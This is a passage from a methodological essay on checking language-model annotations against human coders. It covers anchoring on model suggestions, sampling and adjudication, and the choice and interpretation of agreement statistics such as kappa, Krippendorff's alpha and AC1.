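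People who worked without GPT-4's suggestions chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had given, while those who saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface displayed them. Schroeder and colleagues also calculated GPT-4's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model assigns wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4's F1 was .47 against the labels of people who worked without suggestions and .79 against the labels of those who saw them, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases.

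The suggestions would also have changed a substantive finding. People working alone applied the label "Basing decisions on data", a reason for getting vaccinated, to 4 quotations, but people who saw suggestions applied it to 19. The researchers would not have noticed a problem from the workers' behaviour, because those who saw suggestions took no less time, passed simple comprehension checks about as often and mostly felt more confident. They also agreed with each other more, with unanimous support for GPT-4's labels rising from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted them in advance. High agreement among people who have all seen the same suggestion therefore doesn't show that the labels are reproducible.

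These crowd workers were labelling subjective themes, but people can also accept wrong suggestions when a rule settles the answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 participants checked emissions figures taken from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures and presented them as the work of an AI. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions in the instructions. They saw only ten tables, so each rate depends on very few errors. The result is still worrying for task properties, where finding a wrong label usually means applying a definition.

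Participants rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the right value for each one they rejected. An interface with one button for "approve" and a form for "correct" creates the same bias. People who viewed AI favourably also accepted more errors, and offering a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

Some studies of annotation are more reassuring. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), people who corrected a program's analysis of sentence structure were about as accurate as people who started from scratch, and more consistent. Starting from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. Students in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many wrong suggestions and didn't accept suggestions more often as they went on. This shows that their trust didn't grow, but the suggestions may have influenced them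 from the start. However, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found that annotators who edited a program's output were biased towards it, which made the program look more accurate than it was.

These results are compatible, because showing suggestions can be a sensible way to produce labels quickly but is a poor way to test the model that made them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) gets some of the benefits of both blind and assisted labelling by revealing the model's labels only after annotators have made their own judgement. The model sometimes found clues that people had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. A researcher who works this way should store both labels, using the blind one to measure agreement and the revised one to improve the data.

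### Hiding the model's labels among decoys

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a design between approval and blind coding. The model Qwen3-32B had listed the core skills needed for tasks in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. For 50 of these tasks, the researchers mixed the 196 skills it had proposed with 165 decoys, skills listed for other tasks in the same field. Two people selected the skills that each task needed, without knowing which were decoys. On average, they accepted 92.6% of the proposed skills and 5.2% of the decoys. Both people accepted 85.2% of the proposed skills, and Cohen's kappa for their agreement was 0.79.

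The decoys make the 92.6% much more informative than an ordinary approval rate, because people who accepted anything plausible would have selected many decoys too. The design can therefore expose skills that don't belong to a task, but how well it does so depends on how plausible the decoys are. For the invoice task, almost anyone would reject "portfolio risk assessment", while "fraud detection" would take some thought. Even if people rarely accept decoys from other tasks, they might not notice when the model's own label is slightly wrong.

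Decoys can't reveal missing skills, because nobody can select a skill that isn't on the list. Guan and colleagues asked about omissions separately, and both people judged the model's list of skills at least mostly complete for 49 of the 50 tasks. But this question again asked people to approve the model's answer, and "mostly complete" allows for an omission in every task. To find missing skills, someone has to list the skills a task needs before seeing any candidate skills.

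*SkillSelect-Serve* (2026) shows that people can code skills blind with very high agreement when the choices are narrow. Two graduate students separately rated 300 pairs of a user request and a candidate skill as irrelevant, helpful or core, without seeing any model's ratings. They gave the same rating to 97.7% of the pairs. But each request came with ten candidates, so this design can't reveal omissions either.

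### Who codes, and how many people

Some properties require expertise to label. An accountant can estimate how long the invoice task would take, but a student could only guess. Trained students can apply explicit rules. Crowd workers are cheap enough that many can label the same task separately, but the researcher usually knows less about their background and effort. Experts can still disagree with each other. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support given by language models, and their kappa was .80 for soothing the user but .40 for endorsing the user's views. People also disagree when the coding is fairly factual. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), people recorded how research papers describe their annotators, and their answers matched 79.2% of the time.

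Authors often do the coding themselves, despite Krippendorff's warning about coders who know each other well or have a stake in the result. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) used five annotators, four of whom were authors. Agreement was at least as high in pairs that included the outsider as in pairs of authors. One outsider is limited evidence, but the test takes little extra work.

With only one human coder, researchers can't tell whether a mismatch between the human's label and the model's is the model's error. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert coded 320 of the responses that models gave when users disagreed with them, and a second expert coded 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels. On one label, the model's kappa with the first expert was 0.52 and the second expert's was 0.54, so the model agreed with the first expert about as well as another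 expert did. The two coders also need to label enough of the same items to give a stable agreement figure. For *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two authors labelled 100 items between them but had only 22 in common. They agreed on 20 of those (91%), and one more disagreement would have lowered the figure to 86%.

Three coders can produce a majority label, but they often miss real ambiguity. If half of qualified people would assign the invoice task to an accountant and half to a bookkeeping clerk, three coders would be unanimous a quarter of the time. A researcher who wants to know which tasks people disagree on needs more coders, at least for some tasks.

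Training annotators removes simple misunderstandings. Before coding research papers for *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), all 32 annotators had to score at least 95% on a 100-item test. When they coded the papers, they agreed 89.8% of the time on the main group of categories before any discussion. Researchers should publish the training material and its answers.

Coders also need enough time. The *RITE* participants had about 50 minutes to judge 50 attempts, each with a full record of what the agent had done. The majority judgment was that 89 of the 100 attempts succeeded, while the automatic judge passed 69. *RITE* suggests that people sometimes accepted answers that were only broadly responsive, and having about a minute per attempt would encourage that. If hurried human labels are used to check a model, its correct labels can be counted as errors. A pilot with a few tasks shows how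 long careful coding takes, so the researcher can set the workload and pay accordingly.

### Which tasks people code

A simple random sample gives an unbiased estimate of agreement across the collection but contains few examples of rare properties. A stratified sample solves this by taking a set number of tasks from each group, such as each benchmark or label, but its raw agreement rate then describes the sample, not the collection.

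In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, experts agreed with each other on 93% of texts that several models had labelled alike, but on only 60% of texts that the models had labelled differently. A sample with equal numbers of both would show agreement of about 77%. If the models labelled a tenth of the collection differently, agreement across the whole collection would be about 90%.

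*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) compared the same models with people on two sets of 100 examples, one with many hard cases and one that followed the natural mix. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with people on 87% of the first set and 94% of the second, while a smaller model agreed on 67% and 79%. The pooled figures of 90.5% and 73% reflect the study's equal weighting of the two sets, not the natural mix of cases.

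The makeup of a sample affects what an agreement rate can show, as in Guan and colleagues' second human check. GPT-5.4 had judged whether completing one task would help with another, answering "yes", "partial" or "no". Two people then coded 400 of these judgements for finance and law without seeing the model's answers. After they discussed their disagreements, their labels matched the model's on 89%. The model had answered "no" in only 46 of the 400 cases, whereas a random sample would have contained about 190. The 89% is therefore little evidence of whether the model was right to answer "no".

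A researcher can correct for deliberate oversampling by weighting each group according to its size in the collection. Suppose a model labels 140 of 10,000 tasks as management, and people check 100 of those and 400 of the rest. Each of the 400 stands for about 25 tasks. If all 100 management labels are right but people find 4 management tasks among the 400, the model has probably missed about 99, and the true share of management tasks is close to 2.4% instead of 1.4%. Checking only the tasks labeled as management would not have revealed these misses.

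Like a revised codebook, a revised prompt needs testing on new tasks. Suppose ten prompts all have a true agreement rate of 80%, and a researcher tries each on the same 100 tasks. If their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 86% by luck, but it would score about 80% on new tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that a model agreed with three experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. The experts reviewed 25 records of AI systems' work, with labels from both before and after the researchers improved the prompt. If the experts' first review influenced the new prompt, the 95.7% partly measures how well the prompt fits those 25 records.

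### Making one reference label from several

When coders disagree, researchers usually combine their labels into one, and the method they use can decide whether the model appears to be right. Suppose five people rate the invoice task's demand for quantitative reasoning as 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4. The median is 2, but the mean is 2.8, which rounds to 3, so a model that answers 3 would match the rounded mean but not the median.

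| Method | Reference label | What the label hides |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 | Two of the five people chose 4 |
| Rounded average | 3 | Nobody chose 3 |
| Adjudication, where a senior coder or a discussion settles the dispute | Probably 2 or 4 | How often the coders disagreed, and how much one person's view decided |
| Delphi panel, where people rate again after seeing anonymous ratings and reasons | The level on which the panel settles | Whether people were persuaded or merely went along |

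When human labels are decided by vote, the result depends on how many votes a label needs. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people working without suggestions chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when a label needed three votes out of five. The share fell to 24% with four votes and 8% with five, although the people's and the model's labels stayed the same.

Combining labels can also make a model look better than the human coders. Suppose a model and three coders each get 80% of yes-or-no labels right, and their errors are unrelated. Any two coders will agree on 68% of tasks, but the model will agree with the majority of the three on 74%, because the vote removes some individual mistakes. Averaging has the same effect. *What Users Cannot See* reports kappas between .63 and .72 for two models against the average of the two experts' ratings, well above the experts' .40 with each other for endorsement,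 but warns that this doesn't mean the models outperformed the experts. It is fairer to compare the model with each person separately.

Adjudication can correct careless mistakes, but agreement calculated afterwards is not evidence of reliability. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, fifteen free-text fields have a kappa of 1.00 because the coders entered a consensus text, and the paper says that this isn't an independent estimate. If an expert adjudicates only the tasks on which people and the model disagreed, the agreement rate can rise but never fall, and any mistakes that people and the model share stay in the data. Having the expert also review a random sample of the tasks on which they agreed would expose some of those mistakes.

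The ADeLe researchers used a Delphi panel, which reduces the influence of senior or outspoken members. But once panelists have seen each other's ratings, their later ratings are no longer independent, so only the first round measures reproducibility.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of services that resell access to language models, calculated agreement from blind labels before any discussion and stored the adjudicated labels separately, a practice worth copying. Imamovic and colleagues suggest having coders mark the words behind each label, because they struggled to evaluate their students' labels without knowing which words each student had reacted to. For the invoice task, one coder might mark "find every payment" and another "explaining each one", which would show that they had rated different parts of the task.

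## Choosing and computing an agreement statistic

After a person and a model have coded the same tasks blind, the researcher has to choose a statistic to measure how well their labels agree. That choice can decide whether the result looks good or bad. Hayes and Krippendorff mention a comparison of 43 measures for unordered categories alone, and *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a study in which 20 measures gave significantly different results for the same data. Which measure is suitable depends on the kind of label, the number of coders and the claim the labels have to support.

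### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a person and a model code 200 tasks for two yes-or-no properties, one rare and one common.

| Labels | Rare property | Common property |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "present" | 10 | 90 |
| Only the person chooses "present" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the model chooses "present" | 10 | 10 |
| Both choose "absent" | 170 | 90 |

Percent agreement is the share of tasks that both coders labeled the same way. For both properties it is 180 out of 200, or 90%. But the coders would have agreed on some tasks even if they had labeled them at random. Each coder found the rare property in 20 tasks, or 10%. If each had picked those 20 tasks at random, they would have agreed on about 82% of all tasks, because both would have chosen "absent" for 81% and "present" for 1%. For the common property, random labeling would have produced only 50% agreement.

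Cohen's kappa takes the agreement that two coders reached beyond this chance level and divides it by the most they could have reached:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. To find E, the researcher multiplies the shares of items that the two coders assigned to each category, then adds the products. For the rare property, E is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. For the common property, E is 0.50, so kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Kappa is negative when the coders agree less often than expected by chance.

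Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa's use of each coder's own label frequencies. When coders disagree about how common a property is, E is lower, which raises kappa. For example, if only the model had marked the rare property "present" in all 20 disagreements, it would have found the property three times as often as the person, yet kappa would rise slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46.

Scott's pi, an older statistic, avoids this by pooling both coders' labels before calculating E. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two coders, and Stein used it for the people who coded software tools. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with two changes:

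- A is the share of coder pairs that agree on a task, averaged over all tasks. If three coders label the invoice task "accountant", "accountant" and "bookkeeping clerk", one of the three pairs agrees, so the task contributes 1/3.
- E is the sum of the squared shares of each category among all the labels.

### Ordered levels and quantities

Cohen's and Fleiss' kappas count every mismatch equally. On a scale from 0 to 5, a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 lowers them as much as one between 0 and 5. Weighted kappa, which compares two coders, gives partial credit for near misses. In *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, Gwet (2015) sets out the common quadratic version:

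credit = 1 − (difference between the two levels)² / (largest possible difference)²

On the six-level scale, the credit is 0.96 for labels one level apart, 0.84 for labels two levels apart, and 0 for labels five levels apart. The researcher then uses the average credit as A and the average credit expected by chance as E. Linear weights are stricter, giving 0.80 for a difference of one level and 0.60 for two, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper states which weights it used.

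Weighted kappa can be high even when exact agreement is modest. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations on four ordered scales. Its grades were within one level of the reference labels in 85 to 93% of cases but matched them exactly in only 38 to 58%. Quadratic-weighted kappa on the naturalness scale was 0.72. That may be good enough for ranking conversations, but a researcher who plans to compare "level 3 and above" with lower levels needs to know how often the coders place a conversation on different sides of that cutoff.

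Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between labels that different coders gave to the same task. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two labels from the whole pool, regardless of task. For unordered categories (nominal alpha), the difference is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical levels (interval alpha), it is the difference between the two numbers.

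For the rare property, 20 of 200 pairs differ, so Dₒ is 0.10. The pool has 40 "present" and 360 "absent" labels, and two labels drawn from it without replacement differ with probability 2 × 40 × 360 / (400 × 399), or about 0.180. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.100 / 0.180, or 0.45. For the common property it is 0.80. Alpha is slightly higher than Scott's pi because the labels are drawn without replacement. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, consider this a fault because it gives small samples higher scores, but with 200 tasks the difference is only about 0.001.

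Alpha can handle any number of coders and missing labels, and the researcher can choose a measure of disagreement between labels that suits the data. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with four coders, twelve items and seven missing labels. Alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are ranks, 0.849 if they are evenly spaced numbers and 0.797 if only the ratios between them matter. A researcher should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

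The ratio version of Krippendorff's alpha is often the best choice for completion times. It uses ((a − b) / (a + b))² as the squared difference between two estimates a and b, so 10 minutes against 20 counts the same as 100 against 200. Interval alpha would count the second disagreement a hundred times as much, and a few very long tasks could determine the result.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, also suits numbers. It estimates how much of the variation in the labels comes from differences between tasks. For k coders, its simplest form is:

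ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

W is the variance of the labels within a task, averaged over tasks, and B is k times the variance of the task averages. Hayes and Krippendorff note that interval alpha for two coders equals an intraclass correlation, and Feng and Zhao identify it with this form. Other forms can give very different values. A "consistency" ICC ignores constant differences between coders, so a model that rates every task exactly one level above a person can score a perfect 1 without matching a single label. Some forms describe the average of several coders instead of one coder. If the ICC for a single coder is 0.50, the ICC for the average of four such coders is 0.80. If a paper reports only "the ICC", readers can't tell which form it used.

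### Whether a low kappa is a defect

The two properties in the first example have the same percent agreement, but their kappas are 0.44 and 0.80. When chance agreement is high, kappa can be low even when percent agreement is high. Gwet credits Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti with describing this paradox in 1990. They also described a second paradox, in which kappa rises when two coders use the categories at different rates.

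Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an extreme case. Two raters classified 125 people as positive or negative. Both chose "positive" for 118 people, and they disagreed about the other 7. Their agreement was 94.4%, but Scott's pi was −0.03, which Gwet considers contrary to intuition.

His explanation is that kappa's E is too high, because it describes coders who assign every label by lottery. Real coders guess only when they can't decide. If at least one of two coders guesses between two labels, they will match half the time. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the two labels. His estimate is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of "present" labels. It is 1 when the labels split evenly and 0 when they are all the same. Multiplying it by one half gives the chance agreement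 for his own statistic, AC1:

AC1 = (A − E) / (1 − E), where E = 2p(1 − p)

For the rare property, p is 0.1, E is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88. For the common property, E is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. With more than two categories, E is the sum of p(1 − p) across all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one. AC1 also works for more than two coders if A is the average agreement between pairs of coders, as in Fleiss' kappa.

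Gwet tested AC1 on simulated raters. When 95% of cases had a trait and each rater guessed 5% of the time, kappa averaged 32 to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it. But the simulated raters guessed by tossing a fair coin and labelled correctly the rest of the time. Coders who instead default to "absent" when they are unsure often agree without having recognised anything, and AC1 treats most of that agreement as real.

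Feng and Zhao defend AC1 differently, arguing that coders guess more on harder material, so estimated chance agreement should rise with difficulty. In an experiment and a simulation, AC1's estimate did rise with difficulty, while alpha's fell. They conclude that alpha's correction measures how unevenly coders use the categories rather than how often they guess.

Krippendorff considers the low score a correct warning, because labels that are nearly all the same give little evidence that the coders can tell one task from another. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2004), in *A Call for Standardization in Content Analysis Reliability*, quote his remark that such data could have been "obtained by broken instruments or by coders who fell asleep". They reply that some properties really are rare, and that they had expected many of their own variables to vary little. They had also done the coding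 themselves, so they knew the coders had been awake. Krippendorff later proposed measures of how much information a reliability sample contains, comparable to the power of a statistical test. Feng and Zhao answer that the paradox persists even in samples that meet his criteria for adequate information.

A simple case supports Krippendorff. Suppose two coders never read the tasks and each marks a random 5% as "present". They will agree on 90.5% of tasks. Kappa will be about 0, but AC1 will be about 0.90.

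Gwet's objection is stronger when the coders are competent. Suppose two coders each label 95% of tasks correctly, whether or not the property is present, and their errors are unrelated. They will again agree on 90.5% of tasks, however common the property is. Gwet's formulas give the kappas and AC1s in this table, and the last column follows from the same assumptions.

| Tasks that have the property | Kappa | AC1 | Share of "present" labels that are correct |
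|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 16% |

The coders are equally skilled in every row, so a low kappa doesn't prove that they were careless or that the codebook was bad. But their labels become much less useful as the property becomes rarer. When 1% of tasks have the property, each coder marks about six times as many tasks "present" as actually have it, so most of those labels are wrong. Kappa falls too, while AC1 rises, so kappa or alpha is a better guide than AC1 for a researcher studying tasks with a rare property.

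Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate any of these statistics, as well as agreement on each label separately. For the rare property, the two coders gave 40 "present" labels in total, 20 of them on tasks where they agreed, so positive agreement is 50%. Agreement on "absent" is 94%. These two figures explain the low kappa more directly than another coefficient would, because the coders nearly always agreed on "absent" but disagreed on half of their "present" labels. In Gwet's example of 125 people, agreement on "negative" is zero, although AC1 is 0.94.

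### Closeness without discrimination

Another statistic, rWG, can be high even when a coder gives every task the same label. Lawrence James, Robert Demaree and Gerrit Wolf introduced it in 1984 to measure whether the members of a group rate a single thing alike, such as their manager. ADeLe's published agreement scores use it too. For one task, the formula is:

rWG = 1 − s² / σ²

Here s² is the variance of the task's ratings, and σ² is the variance expected if raters chose every level equally often. For a scale with L levels, σ² is (L² − 1) / 12, so a scale from 0 to 5 gives 35/12, or about 2.92. Researchers usually average rWG over all the tasks.

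Suppose people rate a third of the tasks as level 2, a third as level 3 and a third as level 4, while a model answers 3 every time. The sample variance of the two ratings for a task is 0 when they match and 0.5 when they differ by one level, so it averages 1/3 across tasks. The mean rWG is then 1 − (1/3) / (35/12), or about 0.89.

Interval alpha for the same ratings is 0 in a large sample, because the person's and the model's ratings of the same task are, on average, no closer than two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. In the pool, one sixth of the ratings are 2, two thirds are 3 and one sixth are 4, so two ratings drawn at random have an average squared difference of 2/3. The average squared difference between the person's and the model's ratings of the same task is also 2/3.

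This can be very misleading. For example, a second model rates each task exactly one level above the person's rating, so it separates easy tasks from demanding ones perfectly.

| Model's behaviour | Mean rWG | Interval alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Always answers one level above the person | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The model that gives every task a 3 scores higher on rWG than the second model, which is biased. However, the researcher could measure and subtract the second model's bias, whereas no correction could recover differences between tasks from identical ratings.

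The score also depends on how many levels the scale has, including levels that nobody uses. If the scale had ten levels instead of six and every rating stayed the same, the first model's mean rWG would rise from 0.89 to 0.96. This conflicts with one of Hayes and Krippendorff's criteria for a good measure, that the result should depend on the categories coders use and not on those the codebook offers.

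rWG does answer a legitimate question, which is whether the ratings of a particular task lie close together. It can identify the tasks on which a panel disagreed, for example. To show that a coder can tell tasks apart, a researcher needs alpha, weighted kappa or a suitable ICC.

| Statistic | Kind of label | Number of coders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two, or the average over pairs | Includes matches due to chance |
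| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | Two | Can rise when coders use categories at different rates |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories | Two or more | Ignores the order of levels |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered levels | Two | Depends on the choice of weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, levels or quantities | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Uninformative when labels hardly vary |
| AC1 | Unordered categories | Two or more | Can be high when coders miss a rare property |
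| Intraclass correlation | Quantities or evenly spaced levels | Two or more | Has several forms with different meanings |
| rWG | Levels | Two or more for each task | Can be high when a coder gives every task the same level |

For most studies of task properties, Krippendorff's alpha is a sensible default because it works for yes-or-no labels, demand levels and completion times alike. Percent agreement and the table of counts should be reported with it.

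### How uncertain the figure is

A coefficient from a sample of tasks is only an estimate. A rough 95% confidence interval for kappa extends on either side of the estimate by:

1.96 × √(A(1 − A) / n) / (1 − E)

where n is the number of tasks. For the rare property, this is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) / 0.18, or 0.23, so the interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.68. This approximation treats E as if it were known exactly. A fuller formula, which Gwet reproduces from work by Joseph Fleiss and colleagues, gives about 0.24 to 0.65.

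With 50 tasks in the same proportions, the rough interval is twice as wide, from about −0.02 to 0.91, so the result would be compatible with anything from chance agreement to excellent agreement. For the common property, 200 tasks give a much narrower interval, from about 0.72 to 0.88, because the formula divides by 1 − E, which is 0.50 for the common property but only 0.18 for the rare one.

Formulas like these can also understate the uncertainty in small samples. In Gwet's simulation with 20 cases, about 95% of which had the trait, the fuller formula's estimate of kappa's variance averaged about a fifth of the true value. With 100 cases, the average estimate was close to the true value.

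A researcher can narrow the interval by having people code more tasks that probably have the rare property but, as with percent agreement, then has to weight the counts by each group's size in the collection. Without weighting, the competent coders in the earlier table would score 0.81 on a sample where half the tasks have the property, instead of 0.61 in a collection where a tenth do.

Hayes and Krippendorff recommend bootstrapping for alpha. A computer repeatedly resamples the existing data and calculates alpha each time, then reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In their example, five people rated how competitive a political candidate looked in 40 newspaper articles. Ordinal alpha, which treats the labels as ranks, was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The method also estimates the risk that the true alpha is below a chosen minimum, which here was about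 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80. Those two figures are more useful than the estimate alone to a reader deciding whether to trust the labels.

Their method draws pairs of ratings, and several pairs come from the same article. Because those pairs aren't independent, the interval may be too narrow, and drawing whole articles would be safer. *Measuring Agreement Using Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (Hughes) offers free software with an alternative method intended for smaller datasets. *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)* (Gwet, 2019) provides a package that calculates alpha, AC1 and several versions of kappa, so a researcher can easily check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of statistic.

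All these intervals account for the choice of tasks but not the choice of coders. Gwet calculated intervals with and without the uncertainty from choosing coders for Krippendorff's example with four coders and twelve items, where nominal alpha is 0.74. The interval runs from 0.42 to 1 if the researcher cares only about those four coders, and from 0.31 to 1 if they represent a larger group of possible coders. The wider interval is appropriate for a claim such as "accountants agree with the model", because a different group of accountants might have agreed less. With only one accountant, the researcher can't estimate that uncertainty.

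### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers call an alpha of 0.80 reliable and one of 0.667 acceptable. Both numbers go back to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. He described them as a policy from an earlier study of television, in which the researchers reported variables above 0.80 and drew only very cautious conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80. He suggested the policy might serve as a guideline elsewhere.

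ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* summarises Krippendorff's advice in the 2019 edition. Researchers should aim for 1, can accept 0.800 in most cases and should reject anything below 0.667. They should set a stricter limit when an error could endanger someone's life. Papers sometimes cite 0.667 as a pass mark, but Krippendorff uses it as the cutoff below which data should be discarded.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008) question whether the 0.8 threshold suits computational linguistics. They point out that content analysts in the 1970s coded data to correlate two variables, while computational linguists use coded data in a completely different way. AI evaluation research uses coded data in both ways. A study that relates demand levels to success rates resembles the older work, so the threshold is a more natural starting point for that study than for labels that will train a classifier.

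The other popular scale comes from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called kappas up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their own example, the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. These terms don't indicate whether labels are good enough for a particular purpose.

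For the rare property, these verbal labels are a poor guide to reliability. Its kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, but its alpha of 0.45 is well below Krippendorff's minimum. The interval from 0.21 to 0.68 runs from "fair" to "substantial". AC1, computed from the same codes, is 0.88, which would count as "almost perfect". A threshold written for one coefficient therefore can't simply be applied to another.

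Some papers report instead that agreement is significantly better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider that test irrelevant, because labels can do better than chance and still contain too many errors to use. They ask whether the remaining unreliability is tolerable for the planned analysis. One way to decide is to choose a minimum before coding and require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed it. With 200 tasks, the common property would pass a minimum of 0.667 but not one of 0.80, even though its estimate is exactly 0.80. No fixed threshold can show whether a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

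### One coefficient for each property

Papers that code many properties often report one average. Suppose nine properties have an alpha of 0.90 and the tenth has an alpha of 0.10. The average is 0.82, which passes Krippendorff's threshold, but findings about the tenth property would rest on nearly random labels. Krippendorff designed alpha to assess one variable at a time, and his guidance for coding software includes separate coefficients for separate groups of codes.

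Pooling all the labels in a single calculation can be even more misleading than averaging. Suppose a codebook has two properties, and both coders know that the first applies to about 90% of tasks and the second to about 10%. Without reading the tasks, they independently assign labels at random at those rates. For each property, they agree 82% of the time and kappa is 0. If the researcher pools the labels, half of them are "present", so E falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.64. The coders appear fairly reliable only because they agree about which property is common.

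A high average can conceal wide variation in agreement. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, cite a study in which GPT-4o applied a human codebook to medical education transcripts. Its agreement with people averaged 96%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Kappa averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so agreement beyond chance varied far more than percentage agreement. In their own study, Marston and colleagues compared 46 models on 150 synthetic interviews about needs in a refugee camp. They concluded that overall reliability was not enough for deciding whether to use a model, partly because models differed in how well they recognised indirectly expressed needs.

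Even within a single property, a model can code some categories much more accurately than others. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot data, Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label for response length in 81% of cases, but it found 70% of the responses labelled too short and only 14% of those labelled too long. Its labels might therefore be usable in a study of overly short responses but not in one of overly long responses. For a property with several categories, the researcher should therefore also publish a table showing how often each label from one coder coincided with each label from the other.

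When each property has its own coefficient, each coefficient has its own uncertainty. Even if twenty properties are coded equally reliably, the lowest of their twenty estimates will look worse than the rest by chance, especially in a small sample. Before dropping or rewriting the property with the lowest score, a researcher should check the uncertainty interval for that estimate and have people code more tasks for the property.

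## Deciding whether a model can stand in for a human coder

Suppose a model's alpha with a human coder is 0.62 for the property "requires planning", which is too low for the labels to be used by Krippendorff's thresholds. If two people reach only 0.60 with each other, the model still agrees with a person about as well as another person would. And if AI systems fail more often on tasks that require planning whichever labels the researcher uses, the choice of coder hasn't changed the finding.

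The example applies three standards: a fixed threshold, parity with human coders, and preservation of the study's findings. A model can meet one and fail another, so the claim that a model "can replace human coders" means little unless readers know which standard the model met.

### A fixed threshold

A threshold is easy to apply, even when only one person has coded the tasks. Marston and colleagues applied one to models' coding of their 150 synthetic refugee interviews. Two experienced coders separately chose the main unmet need in each interview from nine categories, such as food and physical safety, and reached an alpha of 0.938. A lead researcher settled their eight disagreements. Of the 46 model configurations, 32 reached an alpha of at least 0.80 with the final labels, and the best reached 0.922.

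All 32 of those configurations passed the threshold, although some were much worse than the human coders. GPT-oss-20b passed with 0.807, but about one in six of its codings differed from the final label, whereas the two people had disagreed with each other on one interview in 19. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the final labels came mostly from those same two people. Even so, a researcher who could hire such coders would probably lose accuracy by using GPT-oss-20b instead.

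A threshold can also be too strict, because a low score may result from the codebook rather than the coder. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recoded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using one yes-or-no property per study. The three authors, all PhD students, coded the texts separately, and 13 models used the same codebooks. Alpha among the human coders reached 0.80 in one study and 0.667 in only three. In most of the studies, rejecting the models for missing those thresholds would have meant rejecting the human coders too.

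In one of the 14 studies, coders had to recognise discussion of an adversary's domestic politics, and alpha among the human coders was only 0.27. The codebook was then rewritten with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance on mixed cases. When the people and models coded the texts again, alpha among the human coders rose to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with them. The models hadn't changed, so much of the earlier disagreement came from the codebook, although some of the human coders' improvement may have come from seeing the texts a second time. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the more detailed instructions. Poor agreement with human coders is much better evidence against a model when people can apply the codebook consistently than when they can't.

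### Parity with people

Under the parity standard, a model's agreement with people is compared with people's agreement with each other, so the model isn't penalized for a bad codebook. In the seven studies where people agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and the 12 models other than Mistral 7B, the oldest, each averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, people averaged 0.28 with each other, and the same 12 models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

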